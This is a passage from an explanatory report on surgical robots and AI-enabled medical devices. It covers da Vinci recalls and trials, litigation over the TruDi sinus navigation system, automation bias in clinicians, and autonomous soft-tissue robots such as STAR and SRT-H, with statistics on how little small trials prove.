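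The following month Intuitive warned hospitals about 47 da Vinci 5 console displays shipped with outdated firmware (built-in software). One or both of the surgeon's screens could go dark. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) states that the robot would not detect this as a fault, so the instruments would stay active and keep following the surgeon's hands. A surgeon who sees nothing will probably look up, which stops the instruments. Under Intuitive's instructions, the person at the bedside would then watch an external monitor and move the instruments to a safe place before anyone restarted the system.

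The third fault involves a stapler on the robot's arm that surgeons use to seal and cut a blood vessel in one action. The FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall* describes cases in which da Vinci showed the firing as complete although the staple line was incomplete, which left the cut vessel open. By 23 February 2026, Intuitive had reported one death and four serious injuries associated with the problem. It recalled one type of staple cartridge in March, and the FDA later put the recall in its most serious class. MedTech Dive reported that the company was still looking for the cause and that surgeons could keep using the stapler with other cartridges.

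The stapler recall resembles the Therac-25 accidents in that the surgeon received a false report that a step had gone as intended. But the surgeon has the advantage of being able to look at the vessel, while the Therac-25 operators could see only a number. With a large vessel, though, bleeding may begin before there is anything to inspect.

### Whether patients do better

The benefit of robotic surgery depends on what it replaces. Catto and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 338 people with bladder cancer at nine British hospitals to robotic or open removal of the bladder. Over the next 90 days, the robotic group spent a median of 82 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 80 for the open group. Blood clots affected 1.9% of the robotic group and 8.3% of the open group, while wound complications affected 5.6% and 16.0%, respectively. These are useful gains, but much of the benefit may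 have come from the smaller cuts, which laparoscopic surgery also offers.

Comparing robotic with laparoscopic surgery isolates the robot's effect better, and two large trials have done this for rectal cancer. ROLARR (Jayne and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 471 patients in ten countries to one or the other. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the laparoscopic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that the robot had no advantage in avoiding open surgery. Complications, bladder function and sexual function were also similar.

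Robotic surgery had better results than laparoscopic surgery in REAL, a Chinese trial by Feng and colleagues that randomly assigned 1,240 patients with cancer in the middle or lower rectum. Surgeons switched to open surgery in 1.7% of robotic operations and 3.9% of laparoscopic ones. Moderate or severe complications affected 16.2% of patients in the robotic group and 23.1% in the laparoscopic group. In 2025 the researchers reported that cancer had returned in or near the pelvis within three years in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the laparoscopic group, or about one fewer recurrence for every 42 patients treated with the robot.

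The two results conflict less than they seem to. In ROLARR, the adjusted odds of a switch to open surgery were 39% lower with the robot, with a confidence interval from 69% lower to 21% higher. The benefit found in REAL lies within that range, so ROLARR was probably too small to detect it. Surgeons' limited experience may also have contributed to the difference, since they could join ROLARR after as few as ten robotic operations of this type. Together, the trials suggest that the robot helps somewhat in a difficult operation deep in the pelvis when the surgeon has had plenty of practice with it. They provide little evidence about simpler operations such as gallbladder removal, where laparoscopic surgery already works well and leaves less to improve.

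### Who decides that a surgeon is ready

When the surgeon makes every movement, the surgeon's training is the main safeguard. In the United States, each hospital sets its own training requirements as part of credentialing, the process of deciding which procedures a doctor may perform there. The manufacturer teaches surgeons to use the robot, and an experienced colleague, called a proctor, usually watches their first few operations.

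In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered who is responsible when robotic surgery goes wrong. In 2008, a urologist in Bremerton, Washington, removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The urologist had experience of open prostate surgery, but this was his first robotic operation without a proctor, after two proctored ones. Intuitive had advised new users to choose simple cases and avoid obese patients. Taylor's body mass index was 39, well into the obese range. During the operation, the surgeon tore Taylor's rectum and had to switch to open surgery. Taylor suffered serious complications and died four years later.

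His family settled with the surgeon and the hospital but pursued Intuitive, arguing that it had not given adequate warnings. Intuitive replied that it had warned the surgeon, who had gone against its advice. Under a long-standing legal doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who can weigh each patient's risk. A jury found for Intuitive in 2013. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict and ordered a new trial, because the jury should have heard that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital. The hospital needed to know the dangers because it had bought the robot and decided who could use it.

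The court's reasoning seems right as a matter of safety. The surgeon was the person least able to judge whether he was ready, and a hospital that knew the advice about obese patients could have made it a rule. But the ruling did not settle how much supervised practice is enough, and two operations can reveal very little. A beginner who causes a serious complication in one operation out of ten still has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of completing two without one. A proctor can also judge technique, but only in the situations that come up.

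Those situations seldom include an equipment failure. Alemzadeh and colleagues list too little experience with emergencies, lack of training in particular features of the robot and poor troubleshooting among the practices that contributed to the worst events in their reports. They recommend that the whole team practise handling technical problems on simulators, which would test readiness for a sudden stop better than another routine operation.

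Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital is a neutral judge of how much training to require. Intuitive earns more when surgeons operate with the robot more often, because instruments and accessories, which hospitals must keep replacing, brought in 60% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A hospital that has paid for a robot also wants surgeons to use it.

### What da Vinci 5 adds

On earlier models, surgeons could not feel how hard an instrument was pulling and had to judge by watching the tissue stretch. Da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared in March 2024, can use instruments that measure force at the tip and reproduce it in the hand controls, as Innolitics describes. Intuitive announced European approval of these instruments in September 2026.

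Of the new functions, force feedback affects the surgeon's control most directly. The hand controls push back, so the surgeon may pull less hard without consciously deciding to. The robot still does not choose or block movements, and the surgeon can pull harder if they want to, but the change in feel can affect the result. Innolitics reports that the robot's labelling warned against using the force feedback needle driver, which holds the needle for stitching, in two operations on the womb because of a risk of vaginal bleeding that could put patients back in hospital. Surgeons who feel the tension in a thread may tie their stitches more loosely, which could explain the risk, but this is only a guess.

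A later addition, the force gauge, shows the same measurements on the screen, according to Innolitics' *Da Vinci Surgical System (IS5000)*. The gauge does not affect the hand controls or the instruments.

Da Vinci 5 also has far more computing power than its predecessor. Intuitive uses some of it for Case Insights, software that analyses video, instrument movements and force data from an operation. Surgeons review the results afterwards, so the analysis can influence only later operations. According to Innolitics, another function lets Intuitive's support staff send configuration data over a network. This does not let them control the instruments, but they can change the robot's settings from outside the hospital, and the surgeon needs to know when they have done so.

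## TruDi: machine learning added to surgical navigation

TruDi is a navigation system for ear, nose and throat (ENT) surgery. The surgeon moves hand-held instruments through the nostrils, and TruDi only shows on a screen where the instrument's tip is inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson company that sold it, added machine learning, meaning software that learns its rules from examples. Surgeons get its advice during the operation, whereas they read da Vinci's Case Insights afterward. Reports of malfunctions and injuries then rose sharply, and two patients who had strokes sued. Nobody has established whether the machine learning contributed.

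### How the system locates an instrument

Thin bone separates the sinuses from the eyes and the brain. The carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, run beside the deepest sinus, the sphenoid. Surgeons look through an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, but the view is narrow and blood can obscure it.

According to the FDA's January 2020 clearance documents, TruDi tracks the position of an instrument's tip. An emitter pad produces a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor in the tip. The computer uses this current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second, and a tracker on the patient's forehead lets it correct for head movements. The surgeon also touches points on the patient's face with a probe so that the software can match them to a CT or MRI scan. This matching is called registration. Robodoc used it too, and it works here because the skull is also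 rigid.

The manufacturer specified an accuracy of 2 mm root mean square. This is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, so a single error can exceed 2 mm. The average error was 0.55 mm in bench tests and 1.1 mm in simulated operations. The testing also included cadavers but no patients. A 2 mm error can put an instrument's tip on the wrong side of a thin wall of bone, though it hardly matters in the middle of a sinus.

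### What the machine learning was meant to do

Acclarent (2021) announced two new functions that September. TruSeg automatically labels, or segments, structures such as the eyes and brain on a scan taken before the operation. The system can then alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest path to a target that does not cross bone.

As Acclarent described them, neither function calculates where the instrument is. The magnetic sensor still did that in the version the FDA cleared in July 2023. This makes it harder to blame the AI, because most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

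The machine learning could still have contributed. A surgeon who says the system was wrong about the location may mean that it showed the instrument's tip in the wrong place on the scan, or that it labeled the scan incorrectly. A wrong label can also prevent a warning. Suppose the system sounds an alert 3 mm from a structure, but the software has drawn the structure's edge 4 mm too far away. When the instrument touched the real structure, the system would still measure a gap of 4 mm and sound no alert. Surgeons had no such alert before 2021, so its absence could not have reassured them then. Engineers can also accidentally break one part of a program when they add a function to it.

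The clearance documents do little to resolve this. They compare the 2023 version with the January 2020 version, which predates the machine learning, but do not list machine learning among the differences. They do list the ability to edit the segmentation by hand, which suggests that the automatic labels sometimes needed correcting.

### What Reuters found

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared reports the FDA received before and after machine learning was added to TruDi. In about three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, describing injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In one case, cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, leaked from the patient's nose. In another,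 the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty, an operation in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. According to her suit, TruDi misdirected the surgeon, a carotid artery was injured and a clot formed. Doctors later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain. Donna Fernihough had the same operation in May 2023, and according to her suit, her carotid artery "blew".

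Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that the surgeon warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting documents confidential. Even if the 80% figure is right, it is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the software identifies four structures out of five or that its outlines overlap the real ones by 80%. These would pose quite different dangers to a patient.

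Before suing, Ralph had tried to question Acclarent under oath. Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, writing for an appeals court in Fort Worth, ruled against her because she had not shown that the benefit of questioning the company outweighed the burden on it. She did not then know whether to blame the surgeon, the company that monitored her nerves during the operation or the navigation system. Her lawyer said the surgeon, according to his records, "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The lawyer also wanted to know who had checked that the software was not making "predictive guesses" about the anatomy.

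Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that "no credible evidence" connects TruDi or its AI to any of the alleged injuries. It said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. The clearance documents name another company, Biosense Webster, as the manufacturer. Both suits were still pending when Reuters published its investigation.

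Integra is right that an adverse event report can prove little. But the companies hold the sales figures, test results and software history that could provide better evidence, so the lack of public evidence is only weak support for their position.

### Why the before-and-after comparison is weak

Reports rose from eight in three years, or fewer than three a year, to 100 in just over four years, or about 24 a year. This roughly ninefold increase is too large to be chance, but several things changed at about the same time.

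Surgeons probably used TruDi in more operations during the later period. The earlier period began with the product's launch in 2018, when few hospitals can have owned one, and included 2020, when hospitals postponed many non-urgent operations because of the pandemic. Nobody has published how often surgeons used TruDi in either period, so the rate of reports per operation is unknown. If use tripled and people also became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even if the device were as safe as before.

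The kind of operation may also have changed. The January 2020 clearance extended TruDi's use from sinus procedures to skull base surgery. If more surgeons then used it there, the same positioning error would have done more damage.

Faulty instruments are another explanation. In March 2019, more than two years before machine learning was added, Acclarent recalled 14 suction instruments because calibration faults made the system show the tip's direction wrongly, according to RegDataLab (2020), a website that copies FDA recall records. Another recall for faulty calibration began on 12 November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch. It covered 1,543 suction instruments, and the possible consequences included damage to the carotid artery (RegDataLab, 2021). Anyone who looks only at the dates could easily attribute injuries from these instruments to the AI.

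The problems continued under Integra. RegDataLab (2024) lists another 265 miscalibrated instruments, and RegDataLab (2025) lists 1,198 adapters that could make the system less accurate than specified when hospitals combined them with certain patient trackers. Malfunction reports are not limited to TruDi. DeviceClearance's *TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, an unofficial page built on FDA data, lists 1,199 malfunction reports for TruDi's product category, which includes other companies' devices.

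One recall does involve software. In September 2023 Acclarent told hospitals to stop using a curette, a scraping instrument, with one version of TruDi's software because the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists 141 units and gives the cause as "software design change". The recall supports part of the patients' case because it shows that a change to TruDi's software could create a dangerous error. But the fault appeared with a particular instrument, so it probably lay in how the software located that instrument's tip rather than in how it labelled the anatomy.

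The two strokes are also weaker evidence together than they seem, because the same surgeon performed both operations. He had been a consultant to Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from the company through 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi. He may have used the system more than most surgeons, which would make him more likely to encounter both its faults and complications unrelated to it.

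Publicity will make later counts even harder to interpret. On its page *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, the law firm Morgan & Morgan invites TruDi patients to come forward. Those who respond may also report their injuries to the FDA, including some that happened years ago. The page dates a recall to October 2025 but gives it the number of the 2023 recall.

Investigators would need to know how many operations used each software version to separate these explanations. For each injury, they would also need to know whether the surgeon was using the new functions and what the screen showed. Some of that information may be lost, because TruDi could not archive patient data until the version cleared in July 2023, after both strokes. On the public evidence, machine learning may have contributed to some of the injuries, but wider use, more reporting and badly calibrated instruments could explain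 much of the increase.

### Recalls of other AI-enabled devices

The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, twice as many as it had by the end of 2022. Reuters found 1,401 reports about these devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true share of reports involving AI faults could be lower, because ordinary software also fails, or higher, because the person reporting a problem may not know that AI was involved.

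Individual reports can make a device look more or less faulty than it was. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that the device had missed only one, and that some of the others were data display problems. The company would not fully explain each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

Recalls are somewhat firmer evidence. In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a letter in JAMA Health Forum that linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device. Reuters reports that this is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

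The 43% is a share of recalls, so it does not mean that nearly half of all AI devices are recalled within a year. Sixty devices would be under 5% of the present list, though the list was shorter at the time of the study. A recall may also have nothing to do with the AI, as with TruDi's adapters. Still, the high share of early recalls suggests that manufacturers are finding faults after sale that more testing could have found earlier. Most AI-enabled devices do not have to be tested on patients. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that manufacturers instead cite older devices that had no AI.

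The FDA may also have become less able to spot such faults. Current and former staff told Reuters that a unit lost about 15 of its roughly 40 AI scientists in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads have nearly doubled. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

### Whether surgeons catch wrong guidance

The recall notice of November 2021 warned of harm "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error". Surgeons can test the navigation by touching a landmark they can see and checking that the screen shows the same location. This check is harder deep in a sinus and may not reveal a wrong label elsewhere on the scan.

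A surgeon's review of such advice helps only if the surgeon accepts correct suggestions more often than wrong ones. For example, suppose surgeons accepted 75% of an AI system's correct suggestions and 60% of its wrong ones.

With these assumed numbers, a surgeon's acceptance would be poor evidence that a suggestion was correct. The calculation uses the ratio of the two rates:

75% ÷ 60% = 1.25

The odds that a suggestion is right rise by this factor when a surgeon accepts it. If the software were right nine times out of ten, the odds would rise from 9:1 to about 11:1, and the probability would rise only from 90% to 92%. About 85% of the suggestions that surgeons rejected would also have been correct. Review by a surgeon would still remove four in ten wrong suggestions, which is useful, but it would also discard a quarter of the correct ones.

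Surgeons in real operations could do better or worse than this. They can move the camera or pull tissue aside to check the anatomy, but they also have distractions, and they may come to trust a system that is usually right.

Experiments in other specialties have measured automation bias directly. In the radiology experiment described earlier (Dratsch et al., 2023), wrong suggestions about mammograms cut inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%, a larger drop than very experienced radiologists had.

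Showing clinicians the basis for a model's predictions is an obvious remedy, but it did not clearly help in a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in the medical journal JAMA. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the small improvement could easily have been chance.

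Another remedy is to ask for the clinician's own opinion first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore makes people more independent without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad. For a navigation system, a check against a visible landmark is more promising, because it gives the surgeon new evidence about whether the position on the screen is correct.

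## From STAR to SRT-H: robots that operate on soft tissue without a hand on the controls

Surgeons using TruDi received advice from it but moved every instrument themselves. Other researchers have built robots that move the instruments through soft tissue on their own. The two best known, neither of which has operated on a patient, are STAR, which sews intestine back together, and SRT-H, which clips and cuts the tubes attached to the gallbladder. The roboticist Axel Krieger, now at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, helped develop both.

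### Why a plan for soft tissue goes out of date

Robodoc could follow a plan made from an earlier scan because bone, unlike soft tissue, keeps its shape. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, compares the anatomy to a road and the instrument to a car, and attributes most of the difficulty to the anatomy. Breathing and gut contractions move the organs, instruments deform them, and different organs can look much alike. Anatomy also varies from patient to patient.

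The operation changes the tissue further. Neighbouring organs hold soft tissue in place, and *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints* points out that pulling and cutting can alter those connections. After a surgeon frees one edge of the gallbladder from the liver, the same pull moves it further. Bleeding can then hide needed landmarks from the camera.

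Breathing moves soft tissue, so a robot's plan can go out of date within a second. If a loop of bowel moves up 10 mm and back every four seconds, its average speed is 5 mm a second. A robot using an image half a second old would then aim 2.5 mm off, which is close to the gap between two stitches.

In keyhole surgery, the point where an instrument enters the body also moves. In July 2026, surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported that they had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs with humanoid robots. According to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, the surgeons controlled every movement from a console, so the robots had no autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that the pigs' breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base kept shifting the points around which the instruments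 had to pivot. An instrument that pivots in the wrong place strains the abdominal wall, so an autonomous robot has to track its entry points as well as the organ.

### STAR: stitching intestine in pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of intestine together, a procedure called anastomosis. The stitches must form an evenly spaced ring, because a single gap can let the contents of the gut leak into the abdomen, which can kill the patient. The work is repetitive and demands precision, so it suits a machine better than most surgery does.

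The first version worked in open surgery, where a large cut exposes the bowel. *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, Children's National hospital's announcement of the 2016 results, describes the surgeon as a supervisor while the robot planned and made the stitches. The robot tracked the tissue using markers that glow in near-infrared light. Its software combined the markers' positions with a three-dimensional image of the tissue surface to work out where each stitch should go, and updated the placement as the tissue moved. Engineers had written the sequence of steps by hand.

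Azad Shademan and colleagues tested this version on pig tissue and in living pigs. In *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016), they reported a better outcome than expert surgeons achieved, whether or not the surgeons used a teleoperated robot. They found no significant difference between the robot and the surgeons in how often the needle went into the wrong place, according to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016). One of the developers compared the robot to "a fancy sewing machine". The comparison seems fair, because a person had already decided that the bowel needed joining and had cut it.

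Keyhole surgery is harder because the instruments have less room and the camera shows less. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) adapted STAR for keyhole surgery. The software generated several plans for the stitches, the operator chose one, and the robot carried it out. The researchers then followed the pigs for a week and compared the joins with surgeons' work on measures including the spacing of the stitches, how much tissue each stitch took in, whether the bowel was still open and how much pressure the join could bear before it leaked.

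This version needed new equipment. In a Robohub interview, the developers describe a suturing tool that reduces the wrist movements of a stitch to the press of a button, and an endoscope small enough for keyhole surgery that measures depth with structured light. The endoscope projects a known pattern onto the tissue and calculates the shape of the surface from how the pattern bends. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* explains that neural networks found where the seam should begin and end.

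STAR's stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons in placement, spacing and size, but the live results come from only four pigs, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, an August 2026 review. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in live animals the robot placed only 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, with an average of 0.34 "hesitancies" (extra attempts) per stitch. At that rate, a join with 20 stitches would need about seven extra attempts.

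A person had to catch these misses, so the final quality of the join was partly the supervisor's work, and the favourable comparison with surgeons was between surgeons and a robot with an attentive human. The researchers, quoted in an article on Wevolver, hoped that a future STAR would detect and repeat a missed stitch by itself. Seven corrections in one operation would keep most people alert, but a better robot that missed only one stitch in 500 might be harder to supervise.

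### How SRT-H learned from recordings

STAR's engineers had to foresee each situation and write a rule for it. The other approach is imitation learning. People operate the robot by hand while a computer records the camera images and the instruments' movements, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from similar images. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to gallbladder removal. The name stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, and a transformer is the type of neural network behind most chatbots.

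The cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery connect to the gallbladder at its neck. To remove the gallbladder safely, a surgeon closes each tube with clips and cuts between the clips. SRT-H performs only this clipping and cutting. It uses the da Vinci Research Kit, a programmable research version of an older da Vinci robot, with two small extra cameras on the instruments.

The team later published its recordings. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, describe more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders that a supplier had sent to the laboratory, about 20 hours in all. They divided the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the gallbladder. For each tube it then places three clips and makes one cut, and after each of these it moves back to its starting position:

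1 + 2 × (4 + 4) = 17

Eight of the 17 tasks are therefore return movements. The difficult ones are the grasp, the six clips and the two cuts.

Two research assistants recorded the demonstrations, and one of them produced 94%. Neither was a clinician, but a surgical resident had trained them. To get hundreds of recordings from one organ, they used clips that did not lock and closed the scissors only partway. They applied real clips and made a real cut on each tube only at the end, and the researchers edited the data from the earlier attempts so that the blades appeared to close.

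A robot that has learned only from perfect demonstrations is known to compound its errors. A small error produces an image unlike any in its training, so its next movement is worse. The team therefore recorded about 5,000 recovery demonstrations, in which the assistant deliberately put the instrument in a bad position and then corrected it.

SRT-H has two models. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, every three seconds the high-level model takes in the five latest endoscope images and produces an instruction for the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, produces a correction in words. The low-level model receives the task or the correction, along with the camera images, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

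For example, if the gripper misses the gallbladder, the high-level model might switch from the grasping task to the correction "move the left gripper closer to me". The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows a more worrying case. The clip applier approached both tubes at once, and the high-level model redirected it to one.

The high-level model chose the right task 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It picked the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, 70% of the time. A wrong choice is often harmless because the model chooses again three seconds later.

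Because the low-level model receives its instructions in words, a supervisor can see what the robot is about to attempt and replace the instruction with a spoken one. The instruction is also more trustworthy than an explanation that a model composes afterwards, because the low-level model acts on it. But the supervisor can't tell from "clip the left tube" alone whether that tube should be clipped.

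### Eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight ex vivo pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed every task on all eight, and no human took over the controls.

SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, ZME Science reports. *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, in Healthcare in Europe, reports that the robot still succeeded when the team changed its starting position and added a blood-coloured dye that altered how the tissue looked. The dye is a useful test of whether the model copes with an unfamiliar appearance, but a weak test of bleeding, because real bleeding can continue until somebody finds the source and stops it.

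The robot paused while people loaded each clip and swapped the clip applier for scissors, which a nurse would do in an operating room. It moved more smoothly than a surgeon on the same organs but took about 41% longer, though the comparison was with only one surgeon. Krieger told Science Friday that his team ran the robot slowly so that people could intervene, so it may be able to work faster than it did in this test.

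People had also done much of the difficult work beforehand. In gallbladder surgery, the surgeon first clears away fat and connective tissue until the two tubes are plainly visible, a stage called the critical view of safety. For the training recordings, humans did this with the robot's instruments. They clamped the duct to keep bile from leaking, and one robotic arm held the organ still throughout. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. If the eight test organs went through the same selection, the perfect score applies only to ordinary anatomy.

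Success was also defined in largely mechanical terms, at least in related work. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates robot models on the same tasks in simulated video, counts the first clip as a success if the applier closes around the correct tube, the clip stays on and the arms move back as they should. These criteria suit a laboratory, but in a patient a clip also has to keep the duct sealed afterwards.

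### What eight successes out of eight can prove

Eight successes in a row sound close to perfect, but a fairly unreliable robot could achieve them. If the probability of failure in each operation is *p*, and the operations are independent, the chance of eight successes is (1 − *p*)⁸. Statisticians usually ask which values of *p* would make the observed result happen at least 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05

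*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Eight operations are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 31% for SRT-H, although the true rate may be lower.

Counting individual tasks instead of whole operations gives the same upper limit on the failure rate per operation. The robot completed 17 tasks each time, or 136 in total, so the same calculation gives a failure rate of at most about 2.2% per task. An operation needs all 17 tasks to succeed, and 0.978 to the 17th power is 0.69, which leaves a possible failure rate of 31% per operation. According to the project page, the risk of failure rises with the length of the procedure, which is a reason for building in recovery.

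The robot corrected itself six times per operation, so its reliability depends heavily on recovering almost every time. If one recovery in 100 failed, about 6% of operations would go wrong.

When there have been no failures at all, a shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer as the full formula for all but very small trials. The highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. The exact numbers are:

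| To show that the failure rate is below | Consecutive successes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gallbladder surgeons most fear injuring the common bile duct, the main channel from the liver to the gut. Such an injury can require major reconstruction, and studies of keyhole surgery generally put its rate at around 0.2% to 0.5%. Eight operations give almost no information about a risk this small. A robot that injured the duct in 3% of patients, roughly ten times as often as surgeons do, would still have a 78% chance of completing eight operations without injuring it.

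The problem is worse than even the last rows of the table show. A robot as safe as surgeons, with an injury rate of 0.3%, would have only a 5% chance of completing 998 operations without an injury, so requiring no injuries would reject nearly every such robot. Researchers would have to allow some injuries and compare the rates, and they would need roughly 12,000 patients in each group to distinguish 0.2% from 0.4% reliably. American surgeons remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so there are enough patients, but no early trial of a new robot will be large enough.

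SRT-H's result is also not directly comparable with the injury rate. Some of the failures that would have counted against it, such as a dropped clip, would not harm a patient. But the test left out the stage at which most of these injuries originate. Surgeons usually injure the common bile duct because they mistake it for the cystic duct, typically during dissection, and SRT-H began after people had dissected the tissue and exposed two separate tubes.

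### Live animals

In a July 2025 New York Post article, reposted by Awesome Capital (2025), Krieger named a test on a live animal as the next step, "where breathing and bleeding could complicate things". His team does not appear to have published a live-animal test of SRT-H since then. In January 2026, other Johns Hopkins researchers announced an autonomous system for inserting a needle into a blocked retinal vein (ICT&health, *Autonomous robot takes a step towards high precision eye surgery*, 2026).

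A robot at the Chinese University of Hong Kong has operated by itself in live animals, pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and clipping blood vessels, according to the university's announcement (CUHK). It had learned by trial and error in a simulator, without human demonstrations.

Shanghai MicroPort MedBot made a bolder claim about its Toumai robot, which operated on the bile duct of a 30 kg pig on 24 December 2025. The Daily Tribune relays the company's statement in *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. But according to tech360.tv, the robot completed 88% of the steps by itself, so people presumably did the other 12%. That figure doesn't show whether people did the critical steps, because it counts moving an instrument back the same as cutting a duct. The company announced the result, which came from one pig, without a scientific paper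 that others could check.

In January 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences published work in Science Robotics on a robot that gave injections under the retina and into the eye's blood vessels. China Daily (2026) reports 100% success in animal tests but, as with SRT-H, a perfect score means little without the number of attempts. The eye has some advantages over the abdomen because it is small and a surgeon can hold it fairly steady, but a very small error can damage sight. GMT8 Press' *Chinese scientists have developed an autonomous micro-eye surgery robot system* (2026) describes the surgeon's future role as planning and supervision.

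Some teams limit risk by slowing the robot down. In *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (2026), software steered a thin camera tube through the airways of a living subject. The researchers made each movement last three seconds so that the tube could not injure tissue by moving fast. The software needed an average of 241 movements, compared with 229 for a senior operator and 233 for a junior one. At three seconds each, 241 movements take about 12 minutes, which is probably acceptable for a patient.

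The most fully reported live test of a robot that learned from demonstrations comes from Seoul. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, used the robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits. They wanted it to learn from ordinary keyhole surgery, which is far more common than robotic surgery but leaves no record of how the instruments moved. They therefore clipped a small sensor unit to the shaft of each hand-held instrument and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits, 135 minutes in total. *SurgVIL* (2026) instead estimates the movements from existing surgical videos, but Yee and colleagues say such estimates are off by 6 to 12 mm. Their own sensors measured an instrument's depth to within about 1.4 mm.

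The team then let the robot operate on four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. In three rabbits, the robot grasped and lifted the appendix, brought up the second instrument and cut through the appendix with an electric current, without the surgeon touching the instrument controls. This took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped it at the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive and apparently healthy a week later.

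Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The researchers attribute the one failure to the robot's controller, not the model that had learned the surgery. The distinction matters to engineers, but a hospital would have to deal with the interruption either way.

The surgeon also had to press a key at the start of each of the operation's four phases to signal the phase to the model. The surgeon therefore decided when the robot should move on to cutting. The key press was necessary because the software that should have recognised the phase from the video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The team is open about the surgeon's role and does not claim full autonomy.

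Current could flow only if the software requested it strongly enough twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator-controlled interlock permitted it. The jaws were closed at every recorded moment of cutting. An interlock that requires closed jaws is useful because it works however badly the model behaves, but it doesn't check what is between the jaws.

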